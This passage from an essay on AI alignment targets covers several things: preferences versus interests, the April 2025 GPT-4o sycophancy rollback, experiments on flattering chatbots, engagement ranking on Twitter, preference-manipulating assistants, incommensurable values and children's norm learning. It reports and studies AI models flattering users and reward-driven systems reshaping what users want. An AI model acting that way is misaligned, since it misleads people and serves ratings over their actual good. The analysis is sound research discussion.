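- They have accurate beliefs about the options.
- They judge well, without distortions such as addiction or adaptation.

A doctor treats a thermometer in much the same way. She relies on the reading without mistaking it for the fever, and she ignores it if the patient has just drunk hot tea.

A practical advantage of this view is that it needs no theory of well-being. Philosophers can disagree about whether only pleasure is good for people or knowledge and friendship are also good in themselves, and still agree that someone who knows both cafés is the best judge of where she should have lunch. All three conditions usually hold for choices like this, so an AI system that serves interests would mostly do what people ask. When the applicant asks for praise, the second condition fails because he does not know how recruiters will read his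 letter, and the third may fail because he is anxious, so his request is weak evidence that praise would be good for him.

A preferentist and a follower of Hausman could train a system on the same choices and ratings. The preferentist would treat them as information about the goal, while Hausman's follower would treat them as evidence of what is good for people, and as unreliable evidence in known conditions. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how often people give high ratings to things that are bad for them.

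### Ratings and sycophancy

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it released on April 25, 2025. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. The company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have produced the flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's conclusion that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

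User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a few users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought this model seemed slightly off, but the users' positive evaluations persuaded the company to release it. OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of evidence it had used to train it, so the check was unlikely to catch a fault that the ratings had caused. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

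Because OpenAI changed several things together, nobody can tell from this episode how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Controlled experiments provide better evidence about flattery and ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one such case, in which the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up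 "commendable".

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to the study's preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

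| Effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | up 2.0 and 1.5 points | up 1.0 point |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (7-point scale) | down 1.5 and 1.0 points | down 0.5 points |

People nevertheless rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but the approval affected both groups' judgment by about the same amount.

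These results show that ratings can reward a reply that makes people less willing to mend a quarrel, but they are weaker evidence that the reply harmed the people who read it. Since no group received neutral advice, some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot. It was instructed to condemn participants whether or not they were at fault, which may have made some of them willing to apologise needlessly. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they do not know who later apologised or whether it helped. Even when an apology does help, it often benefits the recipient more than the person apologising.

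A preferentist can accept the findings and still argue that the ratings are a poor measure of preferences. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that they wanted an outside opinion and thought they were getting one. If so, their high ratings don't reflect their preference for honest advice. Hausman would say that his second condition had failed. The two views recommend the same fix for these users and disagree only about users who know they are being flattered and like it.

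### Clicks and what users say they want

Social media companies usually learn from what people do, since few users fill in surveys. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this works on Twitter, whose algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or engage in some other way. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers compared these with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

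Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the answers normally vary), but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Its political posts expressed far more anger, by 0.75, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, more time spent did not mean that users were seeing posts they said they preferred.

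The study compares two kinds of preference and does not measure well-being, though advocates of interests often cite results like these. Milli and colleagues point out that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. Their own data are a snapshot, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

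The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same posts, about twenty for each user, by what the user had said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore leave people with a more one-sided picture of politics. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side. That rule uses a standard the users did not supply, but only to choose between posts they wanted equally.

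### Systems that change what people want

OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction assumes that if users are satisfied, the system has served them well. This may be wrong if the system can change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

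Carroll and colleagues study such cases by extending the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a fixed reward function scores each step. In their model, the state of the world also includes θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how they evaluate things, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same step can therefore get a high score from the person's later self and a low score from their earlier self, and the mathematics does not determine which score counts.

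Suppose a user spends her evenings reading novels, and her recommendation app can either leave her tastes alone or turn her into a fan of short videos. By her current preferences, an evening of reading scores 5 and an evening of videos scores 2. By the preferences she would acquire, reading still scores 5 but videos score 9. Should the app change her?

Her old self prefers leaving her alone, by 5 to 2, and her new self prefers the change, by 9 to 5. If we score each evening by the preferences she has at the time, her old self judges the first evening and her new self judges the rest. Over one evening, leaving her alone wins by 5 to 2. Over two evenings, changing her wins by 2 + 9 = 11 to 10, and over ten evenings by 83 to 50. A system that plans further ahead therefore has more reason to change her. Averaging the two selves with equal weight also favours the change, by 5.5 to 5, but the result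 flips if the new self gets less than three sevenths of the weight. The average also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves. This raises the problem of comparing utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem left open between two people.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The middle column of the table shows how each rule applies to the reader of novels, assuming the change happens on the first evening.

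| Whose evaluation counts | Verdict on the change | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | For, over two or more evenings | The system gains by making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | For | It ignores what users wanted before, so successful manipulation counts as success |
| The user's at the start | Against | It locks in early preferences, even harmful ones |
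| Those the user would have had without the system | Against | It gives up on helping users to improve their preferences |
| The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Against | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user's now, with no thought for later steps | Against | The system is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
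| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | The designers must defend their choice |
| Every set the user could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Against | It often permits only inaction |

A case adapted from Parfit shows another way that trusting initial preferences can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and once he is a poet he will hate it. The assistant will keep encouraging him because it still judges outcomes by what he wanted at the beginning.

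The same numbers could describe an app that teaches the reader to play the violin instead of getting her hooked on videos. Her old self would have found practice boring and gives it a 2, while her new self loves it and gives it a 9. Many people who object to the videos would welcome the violin, although the two cases are identical in the model. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples and conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right rule. This is probably the best theoretical argument for interests. People who judge the two cases differently seem to rely on a view about what is good for the reader, or about which ways of influencing her are acceptable, and neither view comes from her preferences before or after the change.

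The researchers do not think the problem is hopeless. Parents, teachers and friends change what people want all the time, and often do so acceptably without a general theory.

### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* tries to turn some of those judgments into constraints on an AI system. It divides preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) and tracks how they change along with the person's beliefs. The system should aim at the person's well-being, which the proposal takes to include both flourishing and satisfied preferences. It must do so within limits on how it may change the person:

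- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, such as a work schedule that undermines the family life it was supposed to pay for.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not have preferred a readily available alternative.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the person's preferences move away from a baseline, meaning the way they would have developed under some other policy.
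- Epistemic integrity forbids the system from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The proposal's verdict on the violin and the videos depends largely on the choice of baseline, which it leaves open. The reader would endorse either change afterwards, since her new self gives each of them a 9, and neither requires her to believe anything false. Inner coherence might count against the videos if she still thinks of herself as a great reader, but a thorough enough change would alter that too. The remaining test is bounded influence, which compares each change with a baseline. If the baseline is an app that does nothing, both changes are equally large. The proposal suggests that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, and by that standard learning the violin is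 an ordinary change.

The proposal leaves that choice open. It also doesn't settle how to separate the layers, measure conflict between them, estimate errors in people's beliefs, or weigh flourishing against satisfied preferences within well-being, nor how much influence to allow. Its supporters present it as a sketch and a research agenda, and no experiment has tested it. The most useful part for developers may be the idea that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so that a companion chatbot someone talks to every night would face stricter limits than a tool for renaming files.

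### Objections to serving interests

The most common objection to serving people's interests is that it is paternalistic. An assistant that did so could refuse to order a pizza for an adult who wants one, and it could do this to millions of adults at once, according to one company's idea of a healthy life. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is a reason to argue with him but not to force him. Most defenders of interests can agree. They can believe that a person may be wrong about what is good for him without believing that anyone has the right to overrule him. Most lists of what is good for people also include autonomy, so overruling him takes away something good for him even when he is wrong. An assistant could tell an applicant that his letter contains a misspelling, then send it unchanged if he insists.

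That answer works better for requests than for influence. A system that recommends, summarises and suggests can affect people without refusing them anything, and they can't object to influence they don't notice. Sometimes the system also has no neutral option. In one version of Alice's story, she tells the assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and a few months later she asks it for a burger. Whether it refuses or agrees, it overrides one of her own instructions, so the charge of paternalism doesn't settle the case. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and says that intervention may be necessary to preserve people's agency when their existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. This is plausible for an addict who wants to stop, but more worrying when the company that runs the system decides who counts as an addict.

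Another objection is that people disagree about what is good for them. The nun and the poker player would write very different lists. Hausman and McPherson reply that everyday advice needs only platitudes, such as that illness and loneliness are usually bad, and people who disagree about the nature of well-being accept many of the same ones. Nussbaum and Sen also reduce the disagreement by asking what people are able to do and be. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. A system that protected people's ability to eat, learn and find work would leave the nun free to give up most of it. However, such a list does not say how much security is worth a given loss of freedom, so it would not decide whether someone should emigrate from a poor democracy to a rich dictatorship. A defender of interests has to leave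 that choice to the person or find weights that reasonable people will dispute. (Some critics also argue that what counts as a person's interest depends on the practices they belong to.)

A more practical objection is that interests are hard to measure without asking people. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect and arrive immediately, while the effects of advice on someone's life take months to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else. In some areas developers could measure outcomes directly. An assistant that edits job applications could learn from which letters led to interviews, and it would soon learn that flattery does not help. Advice about a marriage has no outcome that is as clear. Waiting longer before asking for a rating makes it depend less on how the user felt in the moment, but Alice would still give her assistant full marks.

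Hausman's view is a partial answer because it lets developers keep using preferences wherever his conditions hold. They could trust ratings of a playlist, give less weight to ratings of medical advice from people who can't judge it, and look for other evidence when the system may have changed the person giving the rating. But someone still has to decide when the conditions hold, and that judgment can be wrong or self-serving. A company that profits from engagement, for example, has a reason to decide that its users are well informed.

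### How far informed preferences can go

Preferentists can reply by appealing to informed preferences, which handle factual mistakes well. The patient with a cold would not want antibiotics if he knew what they do, and many of Cheng's participants would probably have rated the flattering chatbot lower if they had known its instructions. The reply also covers some cases of temptation, because people who think calmly about tomorrow tend to want what they would have wanted a month ago. In these cases, the preferentist can say that the advice comes from the person, not from an outsider's list.

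Better information does not solve the problem of wishes about strangers. You could know everything about the woman on the train and still want her to recover, even though her recovery would not make your life better. The mother who skips meals may understand exactly what she is giving up. Preferentists could count only preferences about one's own life, but separating these from preferences about others requires some idea of what counts as a person's good.

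Adaptive preferences are a harder case. Some people who have learned to want little are missing information, as the women in Andhra Pradesh partly were. Others know what richer people have but have stopped wanting it because hoping for it hurts. More information may not change what they want. To find out what they would want if they hadn't adapted, someone has to decide which circumstances would be good enough, then imagine these people living in them.

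The reply also gives no way to choose between the reader's two selves. Even if both know all the facts about novels and videos, one still scores an evening of videos at 2 and the other scores it at 9. Carroll and colleagues classify this kind of idealisation under the rule that designers pick one set of preferences as correct. The designers' reason for picking that set cannot come from the preferences they are choosing between.

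Idealisation can also produce someone too different from the person it is meant to help. A fully informed version of a beginner at chess would be a grandmaster, who would have no use for a beginner's lesson. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the informed version would want the actual person to want. The grandmaster would then recommend the lesson. But he would recommend it because it would be good for the beginner, so he is already judging the beginner's interests.

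## The case for the values and reasons behind preferences

Railton's grandmaster recommends the chess lesson because the beginner would learn from it. Most people also have reasons for their preferences. They choose one newspaper over another because they think it is more accurate, or one flat over another because it is quieter. Some critics of preferentism conclude that preferences result from judgments like these, and that an AI system should learn both. Their argument differs from the case for interests because many reasons have nothing to do with anyone's well-being. A woman may want an ancient forest to survive because it is beautiful, even if she will never visit it.

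### One ranking, two reasons

Suppose two annotators, Priya and Tom, compare replies to people who want praise for weak job applications. Both nearly always rank the candid reply above the flattering one. Priya does so because flattery is dishonest, and Tom because candid comments help people get jobs. They then see a case in which a man has already sent his application and can't change it. Priya still prefers candour, but Tom no longer minds which reply he gets.

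The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the earlier comparisons could not predict this. Suppose the candid reply was one point more honest and one point more useful in every pair. A reward function that gives 3 points of reward for each point of honesty and none for usefulness predicts that annotators will choose the candid reply 95% of the time, and so does one that gives 3 for usefulness and none for honesty. In the new case, where the candid reply is still one point more honest but no more useful, the honesty reward still predicts 95% and the usefulness reward predicts 50%. More comparisons of the old kind would not help distinguish the two reward functions, because the candid reply would again be more honest and more useful by the same amount.

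*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem with physical objects. If size and colour always go together in the comparisons, a reward model can fit all of them by tracking colour even though the person cared about size. The paper proposes collecting a short reason in words with each comparison and training on both. The researchers report that this made reward models significantly less likely to rely on the wrong feature, and that it helped them transfer to new tasks without further comparisons when the tasks shared reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to robots that must balance efficiency against qualities such as safety and smooth movement.

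These results are a good argument for asking people why they made their choices, but they don't show that every preference comes from a reason. Researchers could also have separated size from colour by showing people small red objects and large blue ones, but only if they already suspected that both features might matter.

### Thick concepts and observable features

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, unlike thick ones such as "helpful". They describe several kinds of reasons behind preferences: desires, such as the wish to avoid pain; evaluative judgments, such as the judgment that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching; and acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a career. Decision theory usually recognises only beliefs and desires. But desires often involve thick concepts. A system that learns that a woman wants to be helpful still has to learn what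 counts as helping.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that nobody can judge helpfulness from a reply alone, because it also depends on the other person's aim. They therefore object to treating helpfulness as a feature of the reply, like its length, that a reward function can weight. Similarly, to judge whether a research paper is novel, a reviewer has to compare it with what the field already knows, so a text that was novel in 1950 could be stale by 2020. To judge whether an action is universalisable, someone has to imagine what would happen if everyone did it.

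Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to reducing thick concepts to surface measurements, but their argument does not imply that computers can't apply these concepts. They suggest that large language models may already approximate many of them, because the models have learned from human writing how people use the words. A preferentist could answer that a large enough neural network will learn helpfulness without help if helpfulness explains the ratings. It might, but it would fit Priya's and Tom's ratings equally well if it learned honesty instead.

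### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions with three stages.

1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each relevant value, such as honesty or kindness.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs these judgments against one another in a way that suits the context, and arrives at an overall ranking. Some pairs of options may remain unranked.
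3. Decide: the person chooses an action using that ranking, including any gaps in it.

Suppose people who consider how to answer the job applicant score three possible replies out of ten.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Blunt list of faults | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Tactful advice | 8 | 6 | 8 |

A careers adviser might rule out any reply that scores below 7 for honesty and then pick the most useful one left, which is the tactful advice. His mother might rule out any reply below 7 for kindness, which leaves only praise. They agree about every score in the table and differ only in how they combine the scores. A reward model trained on their pooled choices would treat their disagreement over advice and praise as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention minimum scores like these as one way to combine values. Another is to give one value strict priority,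 so that the others only break ties.

They offer the model as a description of people, not as a design for AI. An AI system could use it to infer the judgments and trade-offs that would explain someone's decisions, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from actions. They suggest using a language model's knowledge of evaluative words for the first stage, because decisions may reveal too little about the concepts involved.

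The model also helps explain why ordinary reward learning often works. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A single score can summarise such choices well, but it works less well when people can't or won't make the trade-off.

### When neither option is better

Two values are incommensurable if there is no common scale on which people can always trade one off against the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang. Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways, such as by loving a friend, admiring a painting or using a kettle. Whether they can weigh two goods against each other also depends on the context. A man may happily set an hourly rate for his work but find it absurd to set one for time with his children.

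Chang studies choices that a person's existing reasons don't settle. She thinks the options can still be compared, and calls them "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. On her view, a person can then commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a reason to choose it.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. He would probably still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had expected, just as a small sum of money would not settle the choice between a poor democracy and a rich dictatorship. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

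A simpler case makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose the job applicant mends his letter and gets two offers. Job A scores 8 out of 10 on pay and 3 on meaning, and job B scores 4 and 7. If he gives pay a weight of w and meaning a weight of 1 − w, their overall scores are

A = 8w + 3(1 − w)

B = 4w + 7(1 − w)

On reflection, he thinks that any weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable and that no single weight is correct.

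| Weight on pay | Job A | Job B | Job A with its pay raised to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 7.2 |

Neither job is better at every weight on pay. Raising A's pay to 9 makes it better than the original A at every weight, but B is still better whenever the weight on pay is below about 0.44. If he had been indifferent between A and B, the raise would have made him prefer A. It doesn't, so he was not indifferent.

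Raising A's score for pay to 10 would not settle the choice, since A would still score only 5.1 if pay had a weight of 0.3. But if A's score for meaning rose from 3 to 6 instead, A would win at every weight he considers reasonable. So people can often choose between options that involve incommensurable values, as long as one option is better by a large enough margin.

Some philosophers think there is a correct weight, say 0.55, and the applicant just doesn't know it. Wang replies that Sartre's student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. The difficulty therefore need not come from ignorance of the consequences. But the student could know all the consequences and still not know how much each should count, so the example doesn't refute the view that a correct weight exists, and Wang doesn't claim it does. Using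 a range of weights is also a problem, because a person who can't name one exact weight probably can't name two exact limits.

### What a single score does to a hard choice

Suppose an AI careers service learns from thousands of people who had the same two job offers, and half took A while half took B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the jobs equal rewards, as if everyone had been indifferent. If the service has learned a weight of 0.5 for pay, raising A's pay to 9 puts A half a point ahead. The formula now predicts that 62% of people will choose A, and a service that maximises reward will recommend A to all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that AI systems could steer people into particular careers this way before they have formed a preference.

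Making the machine uncertain about the reward, as Russell recommends, only partly solves this. A machine that considered every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely would ask the applicant before acting, but it would treat his answer as evidence of a weight he had held all along. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or been torn and then talked themselves into it. The record of the choice is the same in all three cases.

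Engineers sometimes avoid a single score by using Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good by every measure and better by at least one. This would keep both of the applicant's offers, but it would also keep a third job that scored 9 on pay and 0 on meaning, although A beats that job at every weight he considers reasonable. Pareto optimisation therefore doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

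Wang suggests combining several reward models that give the values slightly different weights. If every model ranks A first, the system prefers A, and if every model scores the options equally, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the system marks the choice as hard. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it would correctly mark the applicant's choice as hard both before and after the raise. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It would also be a poor fit for a self-driving car, which can't stop to consult its passengers about every trade-off between comfort and speed.

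For slower decisions, people can make the hard choice themselves. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing out donated livers. If a liver can travel further, the sickest patients have a better chance of getting one wherever they live, but the liver spends longer in transit. The researchers identified the policies that did worse than others on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

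### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have tested whether people really have gaps in their preferences. This is difficult because experiments usually reveal preferences by making people choose, and people can choose without having a preference. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked more than 1,300 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank the gambles, call them equally good, or say that they didn't know which they preferred. The researchers used the rankings to predict what each person would choose in a question that person never saw, and paid them according to the prediction. People therefore had little reason to guess when they had no preference, since a guess could only make the prediction less accurate.

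In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, though they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share who did so at least once rose to 76%. That share was about the same when the researchers told people the probabilities, so uncertainty about them was not the main cause. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

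The researchers also made people choose between the same gambles without the option to decline, and these choices broke the transitivity axiom much more often. About 95% of participants reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions of the task. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as gaps in their preferences that people did not report, although some could be mistakes. The reversals were most common on the questions that other people had declined to answer. Mistakes alone would explain this pattern only if people also made more mistakes on those questions.

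Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested whether people have incomplete preferences between gambles with known and unknown odds. About half of the participants made choices inconsistent with complete preferences that satisfy a version of the independence axiom limited to mixing in sure payments. In a further experiment to find out why, about half of these people behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third seemed to like leaving the choice to chance, and the rest fitted both explanations. Even in a careful experiment, then, incomplete preferences are only one possible explanation for such choices.

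Together, the two studies are good evidence that the completeness axiom does not describe everyone. They are weaker evidence for incommensurable values, because all the gambles paid out in money. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple decisions. The 3% figure can reasonably reassure a preferentist, at least about choices this simple. The experiments do not show how often people have gaps in their preferences when they face very different choices, such as whether to fight or stay with one's mother.

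### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences mix people's values with other influences on their behaviour, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. To support her, an assistant would need to know which motive she has.

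They add that a ranking leaves out the reasons people give one another. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits because some speech threatens people's dignity and safety. Each side can challenge the other's reasons and might change its mind. A preference model records only that the groups rank the options differently, as it would for a difference in taste. It also represents the rejection of slavery as a change in what people happened to want, not as an improvement.

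Developers could avoid rankings by writing values down in plain language, and many now do. A company may give its language model a written "constitution" of principles such as being helpful and harmless. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and think it leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the ideas. Adding "but be safe" after an accident might make the model refuse all medical questions. People also tend to contribute slogans such as "Family Values", which could stand for a concern about children's welfare or just signal which political party someone supports.

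Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which impose some structure on what counts as a value without deciding which values are right. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they can express. They describe four kinds of structure, which designers can combine:

- Limit what values can be about, for example by leaving out things that people want only as a means to something else.
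- Connect each value or norm to a real situation or practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if some community actually upholds it.
- Check that a value does the job values do, for example that it remains useful across many situations and points of view.
- Require a new value to improve on an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

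One version treats values as policies of attention, meaning the things a person looks for when making a choice that matters to them. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant might assume that she wants better blood test results. If it asked what she notices on a good day, it might learn that she looks for energy and pleasure in moving about. It could then suggest a dance class over a treadmill, though both might do the same for her cholesterol. (Researchers have used this format to collect values from the public in a "moral graph".)

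The comparison with grammar makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is. In one example from Edelman and colleagues, the limit on what values can be about excludes "acquiring wealth" because people want wealth only for what it brings. Pay was half of the applicant's decision between two jobs. A defender of the proposal would ask him what he wants the money for, and he might say security for his family, which could count as a value. But if he insisted that he wanted to be rich for its own sake, the system would have to reject his answer because of its content.

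### Can a utility function include the reasons?

A preferentist can accept much of this and put the reasons into the utility function. Instead of scoring whole replies, the function could score their honesty, kindness and usefulness and give each a weight. Priya and Tom would then have different weights, and the model would predict that their preferences diverge once the application has been sent. A preferentist could also represent incomplete preferences with a set of weightings instead of a single one, as some of the work on Harsanyi's theorem does. Defenders of values might see this as a concession, but a preferentist can accept that preferences come from reasons and keep the main aim, which is for AI to satisfy those preferences.

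Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that even when a utility function gives the right trade-off, it doesn't include the justification. This matters if the user wants to challenge the advice, or if the situation changes in a way that undermines the justification. Edelman and colleagues raise a further difficulty about how to find the features. Researchers could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, they have to ask about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure, and they can choose those cases only if they already have some idea of what integrity is. Edelman and colleagues conclude that preferentists rely on a theory of values without admitting it. The argument works well against anyone who claims that preference data need no interpretation, but a preferentist who openly chooses features with the help of psychologists and philosophers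 can agree with it.

The two positions probably differ most over what an AI should do when someone's request conflicts with their reasons. If the user who wants to enjoy moving about asks for a gruelling treadmill schedule, a preferentist assistant has to decide whether the request is a mistake or a new preference. An assistant that knew her reasons could point out the conflict and let her resolve it. But reasons can be bad. A man who thinks family honour requires him to punish his sister is acting on a value, and "honour" is a thick concept. An assistant that learned his reasons in full would understand him better, but it would still need some other basis for refusing to help.

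### Reasons people invent afterwards

A more serious problem is that people often don't know why they prefer what they do. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people readily explain choices they never made. If an AI system treats such explanations as the causes of people's preferences, it may predict their next choices less accurately than if it had ignored the explanations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify an action even if they did not cause it, and that an AI system should look for the justification. They reply similarly about habits. People do not go through three stages each time they buy milk, but they may be repeating the result of an earlier decision, and the habit can still make sense in light of their values. This is a good answer if the purpose is to act in ways that people would stand by. It does not support the claim that knowing people's reasons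 helps to predict their choices in new cases, because prediction depends on what actually causes those choices. Suppose Tom says he cares about usefulness but in fact just likes confident writing. A system that believed him would predict his ratings badly, though he might still prefer it to follow the principle he stated.

There is also little evidence so far that richer models of value work better in practice. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Wang expects preference data to remain important because they are plentiful, and because the alternatives depend more on experts and are therefore less democratic. A fair test would be to train two systems on the same comparisons, give only one of them people's reasons as well, and see which gives better advice when those reasons favour different options. The work on size and colour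 is a simple version of this test. Career advice would be a harder one, since people's reasons for choosing a job are less obvious, even to themselves, than the size of an object.

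## The case that norms and practices come first

Some philosophers and social scientists think people learn norms and practices from others, and that people's preferences, values and interests depend on what they have learned. People who can't explain why they prefer something often know what others expect of them. Few adults could say how far apart two people should stand when they talk, but almost everyone notices when a stranger stands too close. On this view, most conduct is guided by norms that people recognize but can't easily state.

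The claim that norms come first can mean several things. Norms may come first in time, because children learn and enforce rules before they can state their values. They may come first in explaining behavior, because most conduct is habitual and fits the situation. Practices may also come first because some wants could not exist without them. Nobody could want to checkmate an opponent, for example, if nobody had invented chess. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none by itself settles what an AI system should aim at.

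### Norms and young children

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether two- and three-year-olds understand that games have rules. An experimenter taught a child a game, then a puppet asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement where it was not a mistake. According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, a later paper, the three-year-olds and to some extent the two-year-olds protested at the mistakes in normative language, although the mistakes did them no harm. The protests matter because, according to the review *The emergence of human prosociality*, a child who follows a rule may only want to stay out of trouble, but one who corrects somebody else seems to care about how the group does things.

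Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child said which plate, cup, tea and snack they felt like using. Before the child picked up each item, someone on a video call chose one of the less attractive options, such as vegetables instead of a doughnut. The speaker presented half of these choices as norms ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and the other half only as what she felt like using that day. Children switched to her option in 28% of trials when she stated a norm and in 18% when she stated a preference. The difference appeared whether the speaker was an adult or a six-year-old, so deference to adults probably does not explain it.

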